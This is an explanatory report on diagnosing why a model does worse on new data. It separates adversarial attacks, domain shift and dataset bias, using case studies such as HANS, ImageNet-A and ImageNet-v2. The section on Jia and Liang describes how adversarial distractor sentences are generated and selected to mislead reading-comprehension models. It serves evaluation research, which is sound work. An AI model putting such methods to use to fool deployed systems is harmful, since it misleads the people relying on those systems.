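# Telling adversarial, domain-shift and dataset-bias failures apart when a model does worse on new data

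## The three causes of failure and how they differ

A supervised machine-learning model learns a task from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show. Developers usually hold out some examples from training and use the share the model gets right to estimate how it will do on new data. This estimate is often too high. Suppose a classifier names the animal correctly in 90% of held-out photographs but only 70% of new ones. Somebody may have altered the new photographs to fool it. They may come from a different region and different cameras. Or the classifier may have learned to recognise snow instead of polar bears, and the new photographs show polar bears on grass.

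Some notation helps to keep these explanations apart. The *source data* are the training data together with held-out data from the same collection; $P$ is their distribution, meaning how often each pair of an input $X$ and a label $Y$ turns up. The *target data* are the new data on which the model does worse, and $Q$ is their distribution. For a model $f$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, the expected loss on each is

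$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the expected loss is the error rate, here about 0.10 and 0.30. These values are approximate because, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, nobody knows the true distribution, so evaluators estimate the expected loss from a finite test set. If $P$ and $Q$ were identical, the two expected losses would be identical, so a real drop in performance always means that the distribution changed. Attributing the drop to "distribution shift" therefore describes it again without identifying its cause.

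### Attack, domain shift and dataset bias

An *adversarial failure* is an error on an input that someone chose or altered to make the model err. In the standard example, recounted in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a neural network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a slight change that people cannot see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines such inputs by the alteration, as small changes to existing examples that are deliberately the worst possible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition, which requires only that an adversary supplied the input. The wider definition suits diagnosis better because it includes attacks that any viewer would notice. In one of that paper's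 cases, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop or re-film the picture to get it past a copyright filter.

A *domain-shift failure* is an error that arises because the target data come from a different source, period or population than the training data, without anyone trying to fool the model. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this using images from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the original locations and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar at both, so it probably does not explain the difference. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) still describes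 accuracy as routinely dropping when a camera-trap model is first used in a new setting.

A *dataset-bias failure* is an error caused by the model's reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the source data only because of how those data were gathered. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted wildlife photographs by background and tested CLIP models, which match images to text and learn from captioned pictures on the web. One model correctly identified polar bears in 97.6% of photographs with snow and 70.9% of photographs with grass. That gap somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers had kept the animals and backgrounds on which this model's accuracy differed most. Other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, still lost between 9 and 24 percentage points of accuracy across the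 whole collection. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the entire gap in some of these models.

### How one error can have several causes

Adversarial failures are defined by who chose the inputs, domain-shift failures by where the inputs came from, and dataset-bias failures by what the model learned to rely on. Dataset bias can go unnoticed for years because relying on a cue does no harm while the cue still predicts the label. It produces extra errors only when something in the data changes. The change may come from an ordinary move to a new site, or from an attacker who has discovered the cue and pastes a protected tortoise onto a background that the classifier associates with dogs.

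The camera-trap study shows how hard it can be to measure how much each cause contributes to a failure. Beery and colleagues trained a second classifier on images cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Its error rate was 8% at the old sites and 20% at the new ones, so the gap shrank from 22 points with full images to 11 with crops. But cropping also made the task easier at both sets of sites, and in relative terms the error grew more with crops (by 140%) than with full images (by 115%). Background may well explain part of the loss, but not all of it, and this comparison is not enough to determine how much.

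### The scheme of Li and colleagues

Separate research communities grew up around the three kinds of failure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, joined them for models that process text. Their scheme starts from the features of a text and how each relates to the label. A feature $s$ is *task-relevant* if

$$P(s \mid y) \neq P(s),$$

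that is, if knowing the label changes how probable the feature is. The word "dreadful" in a film review would qualify. A *background* feature, such as writing style, is one for which the two sides are equal in the true distribution. A *biased* feature is also irrelevant in the true distribution, but it happens to predict the label in the source data, so the model learns it as if it were relevant.

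One example of dataset bias comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the training examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so models learned to associate "no" and "never" with the label "contradiction". The same feature can be a spurious cue in one dataset and harmless in another, so the word "never" is not biased in itself.

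The communities also make their test data differently:

- Researchers on domain generalization, the study of natural domain shift, take existing text from another genre or population, for example fiction for a model that learned from news.
- Researchers on dataset bias write or generate examples in which the cue and the label disagree, such as sentence pairs that share most of their words and yet contradict each other. Alternatively they filter out the examples that a simple classifier can already solve.
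- Researchers on adversarial robustness run software that swaps letters, replaces words or rephrases sentences until a particular model errs.

For domain shift and dataset bias, evaluators report how far the model's score, usually accuracy, falls below its score on held-out data. For attacks, they report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of test examples for which the attack found an alteration that fooled the model. Accuracy on the finished adversarial examples would mean little, because the attack kept only those that the model gets wrong, though it becomes meaningful when evaluators try the same examples on a different model. An attack success rate of 30% is not comparable to an error rate of 30% on a new domain, because the attack searches for the worst version of each input, while the error rate is an average over the inputs as they arrived.

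Li and colleagues find no one-to-one match between kinds of test data and the kinds of features they shift. Attacks that use the model's gradients, which indicate how each part of the input affects the output, tend to change biased features, while paraphrase attacks change the background. Test sets built to expose one bias often introduce unusual syntax as well, so a single test set may mix causes.

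### Input shift and label-relation shift

Statisticians divide changes in data along another line. Any joint distribution factors as

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X),$$

how often each input occurs, times how probable each label is given that input. In an *input shift*, which most papers call covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays as it was. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In a *label-relation shift*, or concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so that the same input goes with a different label. When doctors replaced one official definition of sepsis with another, to take a case from Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, the set of patients who counted as having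 it changed. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change at once.

Neither kind of shift corresponds to just one of the three causes. A new hospital may have older patients (an input shift), or its monitors may differ so that the same reading indicates a different risk of disease (a label-relation shift). An attack that leaves the panda recognisable changes only the inputs, but a clumsier attack may change the label a human would give the picture.

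With dataset bias, the answer depends on what one counts as the input. Suppose that polar bears and brown bears are equally common in both source and target data. In the source data each species stands on its usual background, snow for polar bears and grass for brown bears, in 90% of photographs; in the target data, in 70%. A classifier whose output depends only on the background will score 90% and then 70%, exactly the drop in the opening example. Now let $X$ be the whole photograph. A polar bear on grass is a polar bear under $P$ and under $Q$, and only the frequency of such photographs has changed, so this is an input shift. But let $X$ be the *learned representation* $\varphi(X)$, the features the model computes before it predicts, which here come down to "snow" or "grass". Then

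$$P(\text{polar} \mid \text{snow}) = 0.9, \qquad Q(\text{polar} \mid \text{snow}) = 0.7,$$

while snow appears in half of the photographs both times. In the representation there is no input shift at all, only a label-relation shift. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) accordingly sets up experiments with spurious correlations under both headings.

Li and colleagues treat all three lines of research as studies of input shift. They warn that this can fail, because gradient-based attacks sometimes produce texts whose labels no longer match how people read them, and some methods of removing bias change how common each label is. Grouping the three under input shift helps in comparing the research, but it cannot be used to diagnose a failure.

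Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of label-relation shift has no definite value when the target data contain inputs that never occur in the source data. For example, if every source photograph shows daylight, the source distribution does not determine $P(Y \mid X)$ for night photographs. Their own measure instead compares each target input with nearby source inputs. Any formula that splits a performance drop into an input part and a label part has to deal with target inputs that are missing from the source data.

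### Conflicting names

Other papers use these terms in different senses. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, list "domain shift", "covariate shift" and "dataset bias" among the common names for a change of distribution. Mohseni and colleagues use "domain shift" for any mismatch between the joint distributions. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes adversarial examples as perhaps the most extreme distribution shift.

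"Dataset bias" is the most misleading of these terms. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time on unseen pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They use "dataset bias" to mean the differences between the collections. Their result shows that a network can detect traces of where an image came from, but a model that names animals may or may not use those traces.

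In this report, *domain shift* means a change of source, period or population with no attacker involved, and *dataset bias* means reliance on a spurious cue. *Input shift* and *label-relation shift* describe which part of the distribution changed, not what caused the change.

### What each cause predicts, and what a wrong diagnosis costs

The distinctions matter because the repairs differ. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ between the hospitals and try *importance weighting*, which gives more weight in training to source examples that resemble the target data. It barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and this has changed the relation between vital signs and sepsis. The right repair is to calibrate the measurements. Reweighting works for an input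 shift, provided the source data cover the kinds of input found in the target data.

An attack calls for a security response, because the attacker can react. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples from it and retrain. If the procedure depends on the model, retraining also changes the attack, and there is no stable $Q$ to adapt to. There is also no dependable technical fix. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes many existing defences as empirical and limited in nature.

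The fix for dataset bias is to remove the cue or the model's reliance on it, for instance by adding photographs that break the link between animal and background. More of the same data may not help. Wang and colleagues found that larger training sets alone did not shrink the performance gap between usual and unusual backgrounds, though better-curated ones generally helped. Removing a cue that did not cause the failure can also do harm. Li and colleagues report that filtering out biased examples can lower accuracy on other domains and weaken resistance to attacks, since those examples also carried useful information.

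| Cause | What it predicts | Repair | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Errors cluster on inputs from people who gain by them; where an unaltered original exists, the model usually gets it right | Security response: restrict access, block the source, harden the model and test it against new attacks | The team hunts for an attacker who does not exist, and the model keeps failing at the new site |
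| Domain shift | Errors occur across inputs from the new source, including those nobody had a motive to alter; labelled data from that source help | New data from the target source; reweighting if only the inputs shifted and the source data cover them; recalibration if the measurements changed | An attacker adapts to the retrained model, or the new data contain the same spurious cue and leave it in place |
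| Dataset bias | Errors cluster where cue and label disagree, even within the source data; changing the cue alone changes the prediction | Removal of the cue: break its link to the label in the training data, or retrain the model to ignore it | Filtering discards useful examples, and accuracy can fall on other domains |

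## Why a lower score does not reveal its cause

The three causes should produce different patterns of error, but a score is an average, and very different patterns can have the same average. On a set of 24 visual tasks in *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on data from the original distribution and 80.6% on data from a different one, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Even which model declined more depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5.5 lost more percentage points (22.6 against 12.0), but GPT-6 Astra's error rate grew by a larger factor (2.6 against 1.8), and neither measure shows why the models did worse.

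### Three stories with the same total

Take again the animal classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Suppose that every held-out photograph shows an animal on grass in daylight, and that the new sample has 900 photographs. Any of these stories would produce the fall:

- Night: half of the new photographs come from night-time, and the classifier gets 50% of those right.
- Missing grass: half of the new photographs show the animal somewhere other than on its usual grass, and the classifier gets 50% of those right.
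- Attack: someone altered 200 of the 900 photographs, or two in nine, and the classifier gets all of those wrong.

In each story the classifier still gets 90% of the remaining photographs right.

| Story | Right among ordinary photographs | Right among the others | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 405 of 450 | 225 of 450 | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Missing grass | 405 of 450 | 225 of 450 | 630 of 900 (70%) |
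| Attack | 630 of 700 | 0 of 200 | 630 of 900 (70%) |

More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of new inputs that the cause affects, $r_1$ the error rate on those inputs, and $r_0$ the usual error rate, which still holds for the rest. Then

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \alpha\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

The two scores determine only the product of the share of inputs affected and the extra error on those inputs, here 0.20. The product is the same whether half the inputs have 40 points of extra error or two ninths have 90 points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the affected share must be at least two ninths, but the scores don't narrow it further.

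If somebody has recorded which photographs were taken at night, which lack grass and which came from a suspicious account, evaluators can score each group separately. They could then distinguish these three explanations, provided the groups contain different photographs.

### When two causes coincide

Suppose the new site has two cameras. One photographs grassland by day, and the other photographs a rocky slope at night. The classifier gets 90% of the daytime photographs right and 50% of the night ones, none of which show grass. Darkness and the absence of grass are *confounded*, meaning that they vary together in the data, so we cannot tell their effects apart. At least four different classifiers would give these results.

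| What harms the classifier | Day, grass | Night, no grass | Night, grass (absent from sample) | Day, no grass (absent from sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness only | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Missing grass only | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Both, 20 points each | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the two together | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The same problem appears if one writes the accuracy as a sum of effects. Let $n = 1$ for a night photograph and $g = 1$ for one without grass (otherwise both are 0):

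$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_N\,n + \beta_G\,g + \beta_{NG}\,n g.$$

In this sample $n$ and $g$ are always equal, so the data determine only the sum $\beta_N + \beta_G + \beta_{NG} = -0.40$. A million more photographs from the same two cameras would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not determine how it divides among the three coefficients. Some statistical methods will still return a division, but it comes from their built-in assumptions, since all four classifiers would have produced the same data.

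A few exceptions in the sample may not be enough to separate the causes. If 18 of the 900 photographs showed animals on grass at night and the classifier got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 23 percentage points. That is probably enough to rule out the 90% accuracy expected if missing grass were the only cause, but not the 70% expected if both causes contribute. Evaluators need new photographs of the missing combinations, or edited versions of the old ones, to separate the causes more reliably.

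### How test sets mix the causes

Many published test sets are built in a way that makes several causes of failure occur together. HANS, a test of natural language inference, is a fairly mild case. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a spurious cue in MNLI, a large training collection for that task. When the second sentence of an MNLI pair uses only words from the first, it usually follows from the first. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. They then wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, but in half of the pairs it does not follow. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors."

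After further training on MNLI, the language model BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test. Across the HANS templates, its accuracy averaged 98% where the second sentence follows from the first and 12% where it does not. Its overall accuracy on HANS was therefore 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. We would expect this pattern from a model that relies on word overlap.

However, HANS also changes the kind of text. Its sentences come from templates, and some are hard to read, such as "The senators paid in the office danced." Li and colleagues therefore count it as both a shift in background features and a test for bias. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, so the sentences are harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), so general difficulty is a poor explanation for BERT's errors, which fall mostly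 on one kind. Alternatively, the model may answer "follows" whenever a sentence looks unfamiliar. HANS alone cannot exclude this, because it has no template sentences with low word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 added pairs in the style of HANS, covering all 30 templates, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. To test whether the improvement would carry over to new kinds of sentence, they ran separate experiments that each left out six templates. BERT went from 0% to 100% on pairs that swap subject and object, although its retraining included no such pairs. On another omitted template, where the second sentence does follow from the first, it fell from 98% to 20%, so it may have partly replaced one shortcut with another. Retraining on the full set of added pairs also improved BERT's results on another team's overlap test, which uses different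 vocabulary and constructions. This is expected if the cue mattered, but the improvement was dramatic for short sentences and modest for long ones, which McCoy and colleagues suspect is because most HANS sentences are short. Retraining taught the model about both the cue and the style of the text, so it does not fully separate their effects.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, combined all three causes in one test. It uses SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. They add a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph, in four steps:

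1. A program changes some of the words in the question. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

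In AddSent, the main version of the test, the program tries all the approved sentences (up to five) on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

The test is adversarial because the program queries the model to choose the sentence. It targets a cue, the words that a passage shares with the question. It also changes the text, since Wikipedia paragraphs do not normally end with an unrelated remark. Li and colleagues list it among the test sets for dataset bias but describe its method as partly an attack.

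The AddOneSent variant adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model, and the average F1 score is then 46.6. So about 29 of the 39 points, or three quarters, are lost without any search against the model, and the search accounts for the other 10.

Those 29 points still combine the effect of the cue with the effect of altering the text. When AddSent made a model fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, so the sentence was drawing the model's answers to itself as well as confusing the model. But a large drop does not require shared words. A search that could add only very common English words, in any order, lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 46.1.

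A higher score after retraining can also mislead an evaluator into thinking the problem is solved. Jia and Liang trained one model on paragraphs with distractors, which raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

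ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and other sources. The photographs covered 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the photograph. They then chose clear pictures by hand from what remained. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the deletions and 80 were chosen for the final set.

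Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on ImageNet's own pictures of these classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Much of this drop comes from how the pictures were selected, because any classifier would score zero on a test made up of its own errors. The filter discarded any photograph that the classifier got right in at least one of ten crops, which removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs. That rule was generous, but the figure hardly suggests that the classifier fails on iNaturalist photographs in general.

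Selecting errors also selects whatever caused them:

- Some pictures are difficult for anyone. On a cleaned-up subset, two people who had scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored 79.5% and 76.7%.
- Some exploit weaknesses of the classifier that did the filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs of this in language test sets. In ImageNet-A many of the weaknesses are shared, and a small model with a quite different design still scored only 19%.
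- Some contain misleading cues. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels.
- The pictures as a whole differ from ImageNet. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-A is about 50 from ImageNet's test set, while ImageNet's own validation and test sets are about 1 apart.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tried to measure how much the background contributes. When they cropped the pictures to the object, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25%. Cropping also enlarges the object, so they repeated the test with objects close to their original size and got 17%. They therefore attribute about 17 points to the background and 8 to size. The pictures had been selected so that ResNet-50 started at zero, and its accuracy could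 only rise, which may inflate the estimate a little. But the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, which was not used in the selection, also rose, from 38% to 49%. Background clearly matters, though EfficientNet-B7 still misclassified about half of the cropped pictures.

Later models have closed the gap. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives an image model's accuracy as 85.5% on ImageNet-A and 83.6% on ImageNet, although the comparison is loose because ImageNet has five times as many classes. It is hard to tell which of the original causes such models have overcome. Xiao Li and colleagues also warn that large collections of web images may come from similar sources to the pictures in ImageNet-A. If so, some of the improvement could be due to *contamination*, which means that the training data contains test images or near copies of them.

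### Renumbered arithmetic problems

The word "attack" can suggest the wrong cause. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) uses it for arithmetic problems with new numbers. A language model works out the formula behind a problem and proposes new values, and a program computes the new answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of $48 + 48/2 = 72$. In the new version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of $30 + 30/5 = 36$. Automatic checks discard versions whose wording no longer fits the numbers.

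Gemma4 scored 74.2%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and GPT-OSS 87.8% on 732 renumbered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 26, 19 and 12 percentage points.

The procedure picks new numbers without checking whether they make a model fail, much as AddOneSent picks a sentence at random. The test therefore measures the effect of a *benign shift*, a change in the inputs that no attacker caused. It would become an attack if someone generated many versions of each problem and kept those that the model got wrong.

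The size of the drop is also uncertain. Barker and colleagues used only problems that GPT-OSS had originally solved, and they measure every model's drop from 100%. But Gemma4 had solved only 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems were typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's drop would be at most 12 points instead of 26, and by the same reasoning DeepSeek-R1's would be at most 7 instead of 19. They may not be typical, since the checks discarded most GSM8K problems and perhaps kept the simpler ones. On two easier collections, MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models scored higher on the renumbered problems than on the full original sets. Scoring each model on the original versions of the same 732 problems would settle this.

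A remaining drop could still have several causes. The models may have memorised the original problems, or the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Barker and colleagues also acknowledge that some faulty questions may have passed the checks, and that some apparent errors may be answers their software could not read.

### The order of work

Evaluators cannot tell the cause from the score alone, so they need further tests. The order of those tests affects how much work is needed and how far evaluators can trust the results.

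1. Check the comparison. A wrong baseline or a selected test set can create a drop or exaggerate it, as with the renumbered problems and, to a disputed extent, ImageNet-v2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test. This is usually the cheapest step, and without it the later ones may explain a drop that never happened.
2. Measure the split between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and labels. This does not identify a cause, but it tells evaluators whether to look first at new kinds of input or at how people measured and labelled the data.
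3. Test for a cue. Evaluators can often do this with source data alone, by changing the suspected cue and leaving everything else as it was. It should normally come before the test for an attack, because attacks can exploit features that the model learned from its data. A successful attack may therefore be a symptom of dataset bias.
4. Test for an attack, by finding out who supplied the failing inputs and whether the model gets the unaltered originals right. If there is already direct evidence of an attacker, this step should come first, since the attacker may still be active.
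5. Run a controlled experiment on the causes that remain. A *crossed design* tests every combination of them, which for the animal classifier means photographs by day and by night, each with and without grass. Benchmarks with several simultaneous shifts supply some ready-made combinations, but evaluators will often have to collect or create the rest. Two suspected causes need four combinations, and five need 32, so it pays to eliminate as many as possible beforehand.

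## Ruling out a faulty comparison

Before looking for a cause, evaluators need to establish that the model really does worse on the new data. The difference between the scores could be chance. The new labels could be wrong, or the new test could happen to contain harder examples. The old score could also have been too high. (Faults in the data pipeline can lower a score too.)

### Chance and wrong labels

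A test set is a sample, so each score has a margin of error. If a model scores $p_1$ on $n_1$ independent examples and $p_2$ on $n_2$ others, the 95% margin for the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

If the animal classifier scored 90% on 900 held-out photographs and 70% on 900 new ones, the drop is 20 points, give or take 3.6. With 30 photographs in each set, the margin would be about 20 points, so there might be no real drop.

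A narrow confidence interval rules out bad luck in the choice of examples, but not systematic errors. If a tenth of the new labels are wrong, the accuracy measured on a million photographs will be very precise but wrong. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. A burst of pictures of the same animal provides little more information than one picture, so the true margin of error for such data is wider than the formula gives.

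Experts can check the labels by reviewing a sample of the model's errors and deciding whether each answer was acceptable. Suppose they find that 20% of the classifier's errors on each set were acceptable answers. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 76% on the new photographs and from 90% to 92% on the old ones, so the drop shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the experts had checked only the new set, they would have underestimated the drop as 14 points.

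Reviewing only the model's errors can raise its score but never lower it, because answers that match wrong labels go unchecked. It is better to also review some of the answers marked correct, and to hide from the reviewers which dataset each picture came from.

Even standard tests have label problems. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people assessed each proposed label for the 50,000 images usually used to test ImageNet classifiers, and 3,163 images were left with no label. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed every mistake that a few top models still made and sorted the mistakes by type and severity.

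### Unequal difficulty

A new test may also be harder than the old one. Suppose the animal classifier gets 95% of clear photographs right and 45% of unclear ones. It scores 90% on the old test, where nine in ten photographs are clear, and 70% on the new one, where only half are. If the new site produces more unclear photographs, this is a domain shift. But if whoever assembled the new test picked more of them, we can't learn anything about the new site from the drop.

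One check is to measure how well people do on both sets. If they do equally well, the new set is probably not harder in general and its labels are probably no worse, though it may still be harder for models.

Another check is to match the sets for difficulty. Let $s$ be some measure of how easy an example is, $A_{\text{new}}(s)$ the model's accuracy on new examples at that level, and $p_{\text{old}}(s)$ the share of old examples at that level. Then

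$$A_{\text{matched}}=\sum_s A_{\text{new}}(s)\,p_{\text{old}}(s)$$

is the accuracy the model would have on the new set if it had the old set's mix of easy and hard examples. In the example above, this gives $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$, and the drop disappears. But the method works only if $s$ measures difficulty accurately, which turned out to be the problem with ImageNet-v2.

### How ImageNet-v2 came about

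Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores of image classifiers. They rebuilt the test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, with similar search terms and upload dates.
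2. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers clicked every image that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who clicked it is its *selection frequency*.
3. They mixed some original test images into the grids, to learn how selection frequencies were distributed in the old set.
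4. For each of the 1,000 classes they chose ten candidates so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old set. They then removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The model that scored highest on the old images fell from 82.9% (95% interval 82.5 to 83.2) to 72.2% (71.3 to 73.1) on the new ones. With 10,000 new images, even a 99.99% interval extends at most two points either way, so chance cannot explain the drop.

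Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. If $\hat R$ is an error rate measured on a test set and $R$ the true error rate on the distribution behind it, then

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(R_P-\hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{old score too good}}+\underbrace{(R_Q-R_P)}_{\text{distributions differ}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_Q)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

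The confidence interval takes care of the last part. To assess the first, they compared many models, from early ones to the best of 2018. If later models owed their gains to tuning on the old images, those gains should have shrunk on new images. Instead the models kept almost the same ranking, and the gains grew slightly:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

As accuracy on the old set rose from 70% to 80%, accuracy on the new one rose from about 57.5% to 68.6%. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but a difference between the two sets of images was the more likely explanation for the lower scores.

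They also built two more versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, choosing images with higher selection frequencies.

| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs, but accuracy varies by 14 points among them. In the same experiment the old images had an average frequency of 0.71. So the matched version looked slightly easier than the old set, but the models still did far worse on it.

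### Why matching on a noisy measure fails

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. It illustrates the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. If we flip each coin ten times and keep only the pile B coins that match pile A by landing heads every time, we will keep about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips. The first ten flips cannot reveal the mistake because we used them to choose the coins.

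ImageNet-v2 used ten workers' votes to estimate each image's true selection frequency, meaning the share of all possible workers who would click the image. Most of the old images had a high true frequency because they had already passed a screening, while the Flickr candidates had not been screened. If eight of ten workers click a candidate, its true frequency may well be below 80%, whereas an old image with the same votes is more likely to have a true frequency above 80%. On average, old images are therefore easier to recognise than candidates with the same votes.

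A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let $s$ be the true selection frequency, $p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$ its distribution among the candidates, and $p_{\text{old}}(s)$ its distribution among the old images. Engstrom and colleagues assume that these are the beta distributions $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$. This makes $p_{\text{old}}(s)$ proportional to $s\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$, so to reproduce the old set, one should accept each candidate with a probability proportional to $s$. But the researchers see only that $k$ of $n$ workers clicked the image. If they match on that count, they accept the image with a probability proportional to $k+\alpha$. Since $k$ averages $ns$, the probability for an image of true frequency $s$ is proportional to $s+\alpha/n$ instead of $s$. The extra $\alpha/n$ admits candidates regardless of how recognisable they are, and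 the new set becomes a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71% of the mixture has the intended distribution, and the other 29% is no better than the unscreened candidates. With 40 workers, that 29% falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only illustrate the formula.

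To check the real images, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets in the same grids and collected 40 new votes for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because the new workers got better pay and needed a good record to take part. But the bias also shows up in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five votes per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

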